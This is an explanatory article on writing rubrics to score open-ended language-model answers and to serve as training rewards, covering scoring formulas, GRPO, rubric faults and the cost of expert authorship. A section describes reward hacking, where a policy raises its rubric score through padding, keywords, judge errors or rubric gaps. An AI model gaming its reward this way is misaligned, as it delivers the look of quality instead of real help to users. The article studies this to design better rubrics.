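# Writing rubrics for open-ended AI outputs: what human authorship costs, and why a fixed rubric falls short as a model trains

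## What a rubric is and how it becomes a training reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work, each weighted by how much it counts. Teachers have long graded essays this way. AI developers use rubrics to score language models' answers, and since 2025 many have also used the scores to train the models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. In both fields, rubrics are meant to turn a grader's unspoken sense of quality into explicit statements that another grader could apply with the same result.

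A criterion is one such statement. An answer either meets it or doesn't, although some schemes allow partial credit. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from finance: "States shocking basis causes nonlinear effects in margin calls". A specialist can decide whether an answer meets this criterion without judging the answer as a whole.

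### Answers that no program can check

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it produce answers, giving each a numerical reward, and adjusting the model to make high-reward answers more likely. It is easiest when a program can compute the reward, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known result or running tests on code. Researchers call this case reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

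A patient might ask a chatbot about dizziness after starting a new blood-pressure drug. Many different replies would serve this patient well, so there is no single correct text to match. A reply might name the likely cause but not say when to call a doctor, or cover everything but get a dose wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) lists the qualities that matter at once in such answers: factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning. Research reports, which are longer, pose the same problem, since two good reports on one question may have different structures and sources.

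Developers had other ways to reward open-ended answers. They could collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, a reward model, to predict those choices. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) objects that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, and need many comparisons. Developers could also have a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10, but then nobody can tell why an answer got a particular score.

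Gunjal and colleagues tested whether criteria help with such ratings. They took medical answers that practitioners had approved, deliberately added flaws to a copy of each, and had language models of several sizes rate both versions. Models of every size rated the approved answer higher more often with a rubric than without one, and the smaller models gained most. However, because the flaws were added deliberately, the test probably favours any method that looks for specific points.

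### Turning criteria into one number

A judge, which can be a person or a model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In training, the judge is usually another language model because people could not keep up. Scoring sixteen answers to a single prompt against ten criteria takes 160 decisions. The model being trained is called the policy, and each answer sampled from it is called a rollout.

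Weights can be positive or negative. A positive weight marks something the answer should contain or do, and a negative weight marks an error. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion's statement holds for the answer and 0 if not. Rezaei and colleagues add up the weights of all the statements that hold, so that errors subtract, and divide by the total positive weight:

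$$R_{\text{subtract}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for each error that the answer avoids, and divide by the sum of all the weights with their signs removed:

$$R_{\text{avoid}} = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the rubric for the dizzy patient has three criteria: the reply says when to seek urgent care (+5), it names the drug as a likely cause (+3), and it recommends an unsafe dose (−4). A reply says when to seek urgent care but doesn't name the drug, and it recommends an unsafe dose. The first formula gives (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. Under the second, the reply earns 5 points for the urgent-care advice and none for avoiding an unsafe dose, out of a possible 12, or about 0.42.

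Most of that difference comes from where each scale puts its zero. A blank page scores 0 under the first formula and 4/12, about 0.33, under the second, since a blank page recommends no unsafe dose. The first formula can also go below zero, to −0.5 for a reply that contains only the bad advice, while the second stays between 0 and 1. If $P$ is the total positive weight and $N$ the total size of the negative weights, then

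$$R_{\text{avoid}} = \frac{P \cdot R_{\text{subtract}} + N}{P+N}$$

so the two formulas always rank answers to the same prompt in the same order. Average scores are another matter. A mean of 0.6 under one formula and a mean of 0.6 under the other describe different levels of quality, and a reader who compares results across papers has to check which formula each paper used.

Both conventions remain in use. Gunjal and colleagues word their error criteria positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), which amounts to the second formula. Their weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for an avoided pitfall. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) follows the first formula. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) also subtracts penalties, but it sets any negative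 result to zero, so a bad answer can score the same as a terrible one. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which covers research reports, the judge grades each criterion from 0 to 4, and the reward is the weighted average.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without a formula, in which the judge saw the whole rubric and returned a single rating from 1 to 10. This version got the best results of the methods they compared, but it left no clear record of which criteria contributed to the rating.

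Their definition also covers verifiable rewards. For a maths problem with a known answer, the rubric has one criterion, "the final answer is correct", with a weight of 1.

### From scores to updates

Many of these projects feed the scores to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a 2024 algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek has used for its own models. Some older methods train a second network, typically as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy should do on each prompt. GRPO instead takes its baseline from a group of rollouts, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, often eight or sixteen, and the judge scores them all. To calculate each rollout's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from the rollout's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then changes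 the policy's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. To keep the changes gradual, it limits how much any one update can gain from shifting these probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The trainers then sample new rollouts and repeat the process.

Here is a group of four rollouts under the dizziness rubric:

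| Rollout | Statements that hold | Penalties subtracted | Credit for avoidance | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5, +3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.45 |
| B | +5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | +0.29 |
| C | +3 | 0.375 | 0.58 | −0.48 |
| D | +5, −4 | 0.125 | 0.42 | −1.26 |

One column of advantages is enough because both formulas produce the same advantages. Subtracting the mean removes the difference in zero points, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. For a single prompt, the choice of formula therefore doesn't affect the GRPO update. The choice matters if the trainers raise negative scores to zero, or if they add other rewards to the score, as *DEEPRUBRIC* does for format, citation quality and use of search.

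The advantages depend only on score differences within the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when every rollout in a group succeeds, or every one fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. A criterion that all the rollouts meet adds the same amount to each score and drops out when the algorithm subtracts the mean.

GRPO also applies the advantage to the whole rollout, without identifying which sentence earned which points. If the rollouts that mention urgent care happen to be longer, GRPO makes both that advice and long answers more common.

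### From ten principles to a rubric for every prompt

Researchers wrote training goals in plain language before rubric rewards existed. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless using roughly ten general principles instead of the tens of thousands of human harm labels that the usual method took. A model read two answers to a harmful request and picked the one that better fit a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on those picks and used it to supply the reward. The principles were not specific to any prompt, and the researchers called their choice of them "fairly ad hoc".

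Two papers from July 2025 used a separate list of criteria for each prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* introduced a dataset of 130,000 instructions, each with a machine-written checklist. Language models and small programs graded answers against the checklists, and the researchers used the resulting rankings for preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, improved by a relative 5.4% on FollowBench, a test of instruction following, and 6.4% on Arena-Hard, a more general test.

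The other paper was *Rubrics as Rewards*, from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, scoring rollouts directly with prompt-specific rubrics that a language model had drafted from reference answers. Compared with training on a plain 1-to-10 rating, the best method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable because multiple-choice questions have right answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the 31% may reflect that judge's preferences. Using one generic list of criteria for all prompts worked less well than using prompt-specific rubrics.

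Gunjal and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, and by then the method had spread. *EvoRS* (2026), in its review of earlier research, cites seven papers on generating or updating rubrics dynamically. Training runs have also become more ambitious. The long-document project uses 64 Nvidia H200 processors, and GPT-5.4 Mini checks every criterion for eight rollouts per prompt. Kili Technology, a data vendor with an interest in the subject, reports that DeepSeek's V4 model relied on rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify.

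### Measuring a model and rewarding one

The older use of rubrics is to evaluate finished models. For HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 clinical conversations, and a developer can use the scores to see how a model performs. The same kind of rubric can also supply a training reward. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on four fifths of a set of 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. The mean score on the other 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, for about $12 in judge fees. The higher score comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen on those same 81 prompts, so the true gain is probably a little smaller.

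Evaluation and training can require different weights. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo et al., 2026) keeps the human-written weights as the standard for evaluation, but during training it shifts the reward toward criteria the current policy can still learn from.

A rubric faces very different demands in training than in evaluation. Suppose it has no criterion about brevity. It may still work well for evaluating a finished model, because that model's training didn't reward padding answers to meet every criterion, so a high score will usually go with a good answer. But when the rubric is used for training, each update makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If padding helps answers meet more criteria, they will grow longer over hundreds of updates. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connects this kind of over-optimisation with Goodhart's law, the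 observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Reward hacking happens when the policy raises its score while moving away from the quality the score is meant to measure. Scale AI promoted *Rubrics as Rewards* on its blog as "particularly useful against reward hacking". Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, later wrote that rubric rewards "remain proxy objectives" and found reward hacking in their own training runs.

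They separate two causes. One is judge error, in which the judge gives credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet. For example, Rezaei and colleagues have a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. Its rubric has one criterion, worth 9 points, which is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. The judge makes an error if it awards the 9 points to an answer that says only that limewater "will react".

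The other cause is a rubric gap, an important aspect of quality that no criterion covers. Rezaei and colleagues compare two answers that both mention the milky limewater and both earn full marks. One adds that the solid formed is slightly soluble in acid, which is true but doesn't help the person asking. The other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues count as a merit that the rubric fails to reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the second answer contains a mistake, and the rubric has no criterion for that either.

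To tell the two causes apart, Mahmoud and colleagues first have a panel of stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same answers. If the whole panel rejects credit that an answer received, that suggests judge error. They then compare the rubric scores with the verdicts of judges who assess overall quality without seeing the rubric. If strong judges prefer one answer with the rubric and the other without it, the likely cause is a rubric gap. A more accurate judge reduces judge error but doesn't help with the limewater answers, because a judge that applies that rubric perfectly still gives both of them 9 out of 9.

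## Writing a rubric by hand and checking that it works

A rubric author starts with the prompt, because a vague question makes it hard to say what an answer must contain. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked physicists, chemists, finance professionals and consultants for tasks they might give a junior colleague. Most of the 80 prompts run to two or three paragraphs and contain several specific sub-questions, so an answer is less likely to lose marks for taking a different but reasonable approach. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 lawyers and finance professionals write 1,100 prompts based on their own work. The researchers discouraged exam-style questions and encouraged the writers to hint at the country or state concerned, which leaves less room for argument about the right answer.

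The author then lists what a good answer needs, including things the user didn't ask for. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, separates explicit requirements from implicit ones. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should probably mention side effects even if the user didn't ask about them. In tests of three commercial research agents, 45–50% of the failures involved implicit requirements or the synthesis of information. A rubric that covered only the explicit requests would have missed many of these.

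### Turning the list into criteria

PRBench has a widely shared set of design rules. Each criterion should be correct, atomic, objective and self-contained, and the criteria together should be non-overlapping and jointly exhaustive. (*PRBench* and *ResearchRubrics* both come from Scale AI.)

An atomic criterion covers exactly one aspect of the answer. If a criterion bundles several demands, a judge who can only say yes or no cannot give partial credit. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) tested the effect of splitting such bundles on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 clinical conversations with 1,135 physician-written criteria. Some of those criteria require "at least one of the following" and others "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same judge regrade the same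 answers. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" bundles lowered scores by 8 to 16 points out of 100, because meeting a single item had previously earned full credit. Splitting the "all" bundles raised scores by 19 points. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, the changes can't be explained by the judge becoming stricter or more lenient overall.

The six models they compared kept the same ranking, so the harm to evaluation was limited. In training, a bundled criterion can hide progress, because a rollout that meets three of its four demands gets the same zero as one that meets none. Bundling isn't always a mistake, though. If any one of three remedies would help a patient equally, "at least one of" is the right criterion. PRBench's own sample rubric has one criterion that gives 10 points only if all four steps are present, and another that gives 7 for any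 two of six tactics.

An objective criterion is one on which most readers would reach the same verdict. "The advice is appropriate" is not objective, but an author can often fix such wording by adding examples. Sharma and colleagues compared criteria with and without short examples in brackets. They measured how well a model judge matched human verdicts using macro F1, which weights each type of verdict equally and equals 1 for a perfect match. The examples raised the score by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.72 and 0.76. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria instead, the score fell by about 0.2. Allowing a "partially satisfied" verdict also lowered the score, to between 0.53 and 0.57, though some of that drop is inevitable because a third option gives the judge more ways to be wrong.

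A self-contained criterion includes every fact the judge needs. This matters most when the judge sees little else. In ProfBench, the judge sees only the answer and one criterion, not the prompt, so one chemistry criterion states that the pH should be 9.05, give or take 0.05, once both acids have been neutralized. If the criterion said only "Calculates the pH correctly", the judge would have to work out the correct pH.

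Criteria overlap when one merit earns points twice or one mistake loses points twice. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggests imagining the rubric without one criterion. The criterion is redundant if removing it would change only how points are distributed, not what the rubric evaluates. "The code compiles" and "the code passes its tests" are both worth keeping because each gives separate information, even though code can't pass its tests without compiling.

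A rubric's criteria are jointly exhaustive if they cover every aspect of a perfect answer. A reviewer can check the other rules by reading the criteria, but checking this one means looking for missing criteria, and the reviewer may overlook some. Trying the rubric on real answers exposes only the gaps that matter for those answers. No test can confirm that a rubric is exhaustive, because nobody can list in advance every way an answer might be good or bad. A reviewer can, however, confirm that every requirement stated in the prompt has a criterion.

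### Penalties and weights

Some faults need their own criterion with a negative weight. For one prompt, PRBench penalizes answers that discuss section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the question. The criterion has to describe the fault itself. If an author writes "avoids recommending a double dose" and gives it −9, every safe answer loses nine points. A negative criterion also shouldn't mirror a positive one. An answer that omits a warning already misses the points for including it, so a penalty for the omission would count the same failure twice.

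PRBench's experts set each weight by choosing one of six levels and then a whole number within that level's range. Akyürek and colleagues say that choosing the level first makes the weights more consistent.

| Level | Weight | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | The answer is inadequate without it |
| Important | +4 to +7 | It adds real depth or accuracy, but an answer can do without it |
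| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | It is a welcome extra |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | It is a small flaw or a tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | It is a serious error in an answer that is still broadly valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | It makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

ResearchRubrics uses a shorter scale, from −5 to +5, and calls criteria with weights of 4 or 5 in either direction mandatory. But the final score is a sum, so an answer can fail a mandatory criterion and make up the points on other criteria. Aich and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Snorkel AI, took the essential criterion with the lowest weight in each of 60 human-written rubrics and calculated how much of the score an answer could keep if it failed only that criterion. The average was 95%.

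They also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more points to less essential criteria. But the "expert panel" that decided which criteria were essential consisted of five personas simulated by GPT-5.5. The result shows that the human writers' priorities differed from the model's, and the writers may sometimes have been right.

A long rubric can also distort the weights through sheer numbers. If an author splits one demand into ten criteria worth 5 points each, that demand now carries 50 points. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, avoid this with a tree. Their benchmark, from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. At the root of each tree is the statement that the agent has reproduced the paper. Its branches are the main parts of that work, and these divide into smaller parts until an expert who knows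 the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge grades only these endpoints, or leaves, as pass or fail. Every other node gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it:

$$s(\text{parent}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s(\text{child}_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the root has two branches with weights 3 and 1. The lighter branch determines 25% of the final score however many leaves it has. In a flat list with equal weights, its share would grow with each leaf added to it. One PaperBench rubric has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 check that a piece of code ran and 22 check that the results match the paper's. In such a list, running the code would account for 92% of the score and getting the right results for about 1%.

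### From a bad draft to a usable rubric

Authors and reviewers need names for the things that go wrong. Qi, Dickens and colleagues, in *RIFT*, proposed a list of eight faults, which they developed by having experts criticize rubrics from five datasets until no new kinds of fault appeared. The revised version by Aich and colleagues has nine, in two groups. Reliability faults make graders disagree:

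- subjective: the wording depends on taste, with nothing to anchor it
- ungrounded: the judge has to check a fact without a reference or a procedure
- non-atomic: one criterion bundles several demands

Content-validity faults make the score measure the wrong thing:

- missing: no criterion covers something the prompt requires
- rigid: the criterion is stricter or narrower than the prompt
- redundant: two criteria score the same thing
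- hackable: an answer can earn top marks through padding or keywords
- misaligned: the criterion grades something the user didn't ask for, or rests on a false assumption
- miscalibrated: the weights don't match what matters

The revision added miscalibrated weighting and separated rigid from misaligned criteria. It also dropped the "low signal" category, which covered rubrics that give similar scores to answers of different quality.

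The patient with the new blood-pressure drug can serve as an example. Suppose this patient writes: "I started lisinopril two weeks ago and I get dizzy when I stand up. Should I stop taking it?" A hurried author might draft these criteria:

| Draft criterion | Weight | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Is clear, accurate and complete | +10 | Subjective and non-atomic |
| Uses the term "orthostatic hypotension" | +5 | Rigid: "your blood pressure drops when you stand" is just as good |
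| Gives the correct warning signs | +3 | Ungrounded: the judge has no list of them |
| Offers at least five tips | +5 | Hackable: five trivial tips would do |
| Cites two medical studies | +4 | Misaligned: the patient didn't ask for research |
| Is easy to understand | +3 | Redundant: "clear" already covers it |

Two faults concern the rubric as a whole rather than any single row. The rubric is missing a criterion for whether to stop the drug, which the patient asked about. The weights are also miscalibrated, because an answer that mentions no warning signs can still earn 27 of the 30 points.

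Most of the repairs follow from the faults. The author deletes the criteria on citations and on ease of reading, replaces "accurate" and "complete" with the particular facts that matter, names the warning signs, and turns the count of tips into one useful tip:

| Revised criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises against stopping the drug without medical advice | +10 |
| Says to seek urgent care after fainting | +8 |
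| Says to seek urgent care for chest pain | +8 |
| Tells the patient to report the dizziness to the prescriber | +6 |
| Explains that the drug can lower blood pressure on standing, in any wording (e.g. "orthostatic hypotension") | +5 |
| Suggests a way to avoid falling (e.g. standing up slowly) | +3 |
| Suggests halving or doubling the dose without medical advice | −9 |

The criteria on medical advice and on the prescriber are separate because an answer could warn against stopping the drug without suggesting calling anyone. The penalty doesn't cover stopping the drug because an answer that recommends it already loses the first 10 points. The rubric is usable but not exhaustive. For instance, a pharmacist might want the answer to ask about other medicines that lower blood pressure.

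### Having other people review it

Published projects organize review in different ways. For ResearchRubrics, one person writes the prompt and the criteria, a second sends comments until both are satisfied, and a third makes an independent final check. Sharma and colleagues call all three experts, meaning people with a strong science or engineering background who are good at designing tasks. They chose topics they knew but were not necessarily specialists in. Such reviewers can readily notice vague wording or overlapping criteria, but all three could miss a subtle error in, say, a question about medieval history.

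For PaperBench, two research engineers draft each rubric, colleagues review it, and then a co-author of the original paper corrects it, often over several rounds. This approach limits which tasks a benchmark can include, because not every author will take part. Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would. Even with this expert help, the team writes that many other versions of their rubrics would be equally valid and that they can't rule out loopholes.

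In ProfBench, reviewers who have written tasks in the same field approve the prompt before the author starts on the rubric, and approve the rubric before the author grades any answers with it. In one logged case, the criteria in a physics rubric relied on variables defined in earlier criteria. The reviewer sent it back and asked for the definitions in each criterion, so that a judge could apply each one alone. Across the project, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign of high standards. It also suggests that knowing a field well isn't enough to write good criteria, since the rubric writers had already passed a test of their expertise and their grasp of the task. The paper doesn't break the figure down by type of fault, and part of the reviewers' checklist is confidential because the data vendor considers it a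 business secret.

Language models can also look for faults in rubrics, but so far they do so unreliably. Dixit and Hosseini had five models apply the original RIFT list to the HealthBench Professional rubrics. Depending on the model, 11% to 30% of criteria were flagged as non-atomic, and 2% to 42% of rubrics as hackable. The same models agreed closely when they graded answers, so the difficulty lay in judging the criteria. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in sound rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name them. It was right 57% of the time overall, but it recognized only 18% of the untouched rubrics as sound. An author can use the faults a model reports as a list of things to recheck, but many are likely to be false alarms.

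### Testing it on real answers

A rubric can look sound and still rank answers wrongly, so the last step is to test it by scoring some answers. Suppose the author has two answers to the patient's question. The good one tells the patient not to stop the drug without advice, explains the drop in blood pressure in plain words, suggests standing up slowly, says to call the prescriber, and says to get urgent help for fainting or chest pain. The bad one uses the term "orthostatic hypotension", gives five tips that include standing up slowly, cites two studies, and tells the patient to stop the drug until the dizziness passes.

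Under the draft rubric, the good answer scores 16 of 30 points (53%). The bad one scores 17 (57%), even if the judge gives it none of the 10 points for being clear, accurate and complete. Under the revised rubric, the good answer scores 100% and the bad one 20%.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal acceptance test. They evaluated Hyperscribe, a product of the company Canvas Medical that writes clinical notes from recorded consultations. Canvas Medical funded the work and employs several of the researchers. For each case, a clinician compared three to five notes, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. A model scored both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the lowest score of the preferred note was above the highest score of the note judged worst:

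$$\min_{j} S(n_{\text{best}}, R, j) > \max_{j} S(n_{\text{worst}}, R, j), \qquad j = 1, 2, 3$$

Here $S(n, R, j)$ is the score of note $n$ under rubric $R$ in run $j$. If the preferred note scores 78, 85 and 90 and the other scores 60, 71 and 80, the rubric fails, because the preferred note's lowest score, 78, is below the other note's highest, 80. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and 3,060 of them (53%) passed.

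Passing shows that a model can apply the rubric and reproduce its author's choice between two particular notes. This is useful for catching criteria that mean something to a clinician but that a model can't apply. The three runs guard against luck. If a rubric couldn't distinguish the notes and the scores varied at random, it would pass only one time in twenty, because there are twenty equally likely ways to split six scores evenly between two notes, and only one gives the preferred note the top three. In practice, the scores hardly varied between runs, and the median difference for clinicians' rubrics was zero. Three runs therefore usually gave no more protection than one, and an irrelevant criterion that happened to separate the two notes would have had about an even chance of favouring the right one.

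The accepted rubrics scored the preferred notes higher by a median of 83 points out of 100. Some gap was bound to appear, because the researchers had discarded every rubric that failed to produce one. The clinicians also knew which two notes each rubric had to separate, so they could pass by describing any difference between them, however minor. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". A harder test would use a pair of notes that the author hadn't seen while writing the rubric.

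The test also provides little information about the notes in between. Each case had two accepted rubrics by different clinicians. Shah and colleagues compared the two rubrics' rankings of ten notes using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For the seven versions of Hyperscribe, the median tau ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. Without ties, this means that the two rubrics put 69% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order. Agreement was lowest for the later versions, whose notes mostly scored near the top and were harder to tell apart.

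The test also can't reveal a flaw that both notes share. If neither mentions the patient's allergies, a rubric without a criterion on allergies can still pass. During training, a policy may also start to write answers unlike any the author used in the test.

### Agreeing on criteria and agreeing on grades

Projects often cite agreement between experts as evidence that their rubrics work, but the figures can measure different things. At the end of the PRBench project, experts who hadn't written the tasks reviewed each criterion, and 93.9% of the time they agreed that it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. In another study, two experts used finished rubrics to grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.589.

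Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each of them says yes, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If both experts mark half of the criteria as met, $p_e$ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.589 corresponds to agreement on about 79% of verdicts. The 93.9% is not corrected for chance agreement. The two measures can be far apart for the same data. In Qi and colleagues' study, people who labelled rubrics with RIFT faults agreed 87% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.64.

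More importantly, the experts were answering different questions. The 93.9% is the rate at which other specialists approved criteria that had already been through review. It doesn't measure whether the list was complete, since the experts judged only the criteria in front of them. The kappa of 0.589 measures how consistently people apply the criteria to an answer. Two bankers can both approve of a criterion that the answer "explains the concept of a collateral upgrade" and then disagree about whether one sentence on the subject is an explanation. Model judges did about as well as the humans on this measure. GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.605 with the two experts, which is as high as one could reasonably expect when the experts themselves disagree.

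Grading can be more consistent than this. In ProfBench, extra annotators from the same fields regraded 1,127 pairs of answers and criteria, and agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two graders. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different tasks and people. Agreement was most likely higher in ProfBench because many of its criteria specify a number or a fact, such as the pH of 9.05, and leave the grader little to interpret. An author can't write every criterion that way. For the dizzy patient, "says to seek urgent care after fainting" leaves little to interpret, but graders have to use their own judgment to decide whether the reply would reassure a frightened person.

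## What human authorship costs

Writing, reviewing and testing a rubric takes hours of skilled work. Several projects have published their total hours, but some totals include writing the prompt or grading answers, and one covers only correcting drafts written by a model. Dividing each total by the number of prompts gives hours per prompt, though these figures still cover different tasks.

### Hours per prompt

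Sharma and colleagues report that the 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria of ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of labour. That is about 28 hours per prompt, or 65 minutes per criterion. They don't say how the hours divide between writing prompts, writing criteria and reviewing both, or whether the total includes the experts who graded 303 research reports to check the model judges. Those experts gave roughly 7,800 verdicts, which at three minutes each would take 390 hours, or 14% of the total. Scale AI, which produced the benchmark, also sells this kind of labour, so it has some reason to advertise a large number.

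Wang and colleagues put the time for each ProfBench task at 10 to 20 hours. One professional thinks up the prompt, writes 15 to 60 criteria with a reason for each, and grades three model answers, again with reasons. The range doesn't include the reviewers' time. Wang and colleagues also banned language models from every stage.

Starace and colleagues say only that a PaperBench rubric took "many tens of hours" on average. That time includes writing an addendum in which the original researchers clarify points their paper leaves vague. If "many tens" means 50, each of the 416 pass-or-fail checks in an average rubric took about seven minutes. With rounds of review, each rubric took several weeks to finish. More money alone might not have sped up the work, because the team found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality.

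The figures are much lower when people start from a draft. For *PPT-EVAL*, Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) had language models draft rubrics for 120 PowerPoint tasks. Six experts then corrected the drafts in two rounds, which took about 150 hours, or 75 minutes per task. That is still far longer than many of the tasks take, since a person can do the easy ones in a minute or less. Many of the criteria are small programs that inspect the finished slides, so the experts had to check code as well as wording. They also tested each rubric on imagined attempts at various stages of completion.

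*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) used a similar mix of people and models. A senior auditor wrote example rubrics, a model used them to write rubrics for the other tasks, and certified accountants revised the rubrics after testing them on several models' answers. The auditors worked a little over 1,100 hours, but that total includes creating the tasks and preparing the reference answers, so it doesn't measure the work on the rubrics alone.

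The table puts the projects side by side, together with the clinical project of Shah and colleagues, which the next part works through.

| Project | Hours per prompt | Criteria per prompt | Minutes per criterion | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (Starace and colleagues) | about 50 (assumed) | 416 | 7 | Rubric and addendum |
| ResearchRubrics (Sharma and colleagues) | 28 | 26 | 65 | All labour on the benchmark, not broken down |
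| ProfBench (Wang and colleagues) | 10–20 | 31 | 20–39 | Prompt, rubric and grading of three answers, without review |
| PPT-EVAL (Gandhi and colleagues) | 1.25 | not given | not given | Correction of model drafts |
| Hyperscribe (Shah and colleagues) | 0.3 per accepted rubric | 5 (median) | 3.5 | Case review, comparison of notes, rubric and checks |

Time per criterion also varies widely, from 3.5 to 65 minutes. PaperBench criteria often require that a particular piece of code exists or has run, and an engineer who has read the paper can write many of these in a row. For a research report, the person writing a criterion may first have to look up the facts.

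HealthBench is much larger than any of these. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation and 185 per physician. They don't report how many hours this took. At the clinical project's 3.5 minutes per criterion, the writing would have taken about 2,900 hours, and at the ResearchRubrics rate, about 52,000. The lower figure is only a guess, but it seems the better estimate because a HealthBench conversation is closer to a short consultation than to a research report.

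### The clinical project's bill

Shah and colleagues' figures show how much the price per rubric depends on what counts as a rubric. Twenty clinicians worked a total of 919 hours over five months, or about two hours a week each. Shah and colleagues value that time at $100 an hour, or $91,900 in total. They report a cost of about $29.50 per accepted rubric, meaning one that scored its author's preferred note above the worst one.

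The paper's cost results list 3,108 accepted rubrics, but its description of the dataset lists 3,060. The paper gives no reason for the difference, which changes the price by less than 50 cents. Rubrics that passed the test but never entered the benchmark make a larger difference. The project needed two rubrics for each of its 823 cases, so it used 1,646 and left out about 1,400 accepted ones.

| Divide the total by | Number | Minutes each | Cost each |
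|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics written | 5,797 | 9.5 | $15.85 |
| Rubrics accepted (cost results) | 3,108 | 17.7 | $29.57 |
| Rubrics accepted (dataset description) | 3,060 | 18.0 | $30.03 |
| Rubrics used | 1,646 | 33.5 | $55.83 |
| Cases covered | 823 | 67.0 | $111.66 |

The $15.85 figure understates the cost of a usable rubric, because nearly half of the rubrics written failed the test. A team that could use every accepted rubric would need to budget about $30 each. A team that wants two independent rubrics per case, and expects to produce spares as this team did, would need to budget about $56 for each rubric it uses, or $112 per case.

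In a survey afterwards, the clinicians reported spending a median of 18 minutes per case. At that pace, 919 hours would allow for 3,063 sittings, almost exactly the number of accepted rubrics, so the clinicians probably produced one accepted rubric per sitting, usually after one failed attempt. Half said they got faster with experience, and the other half noticed no change.

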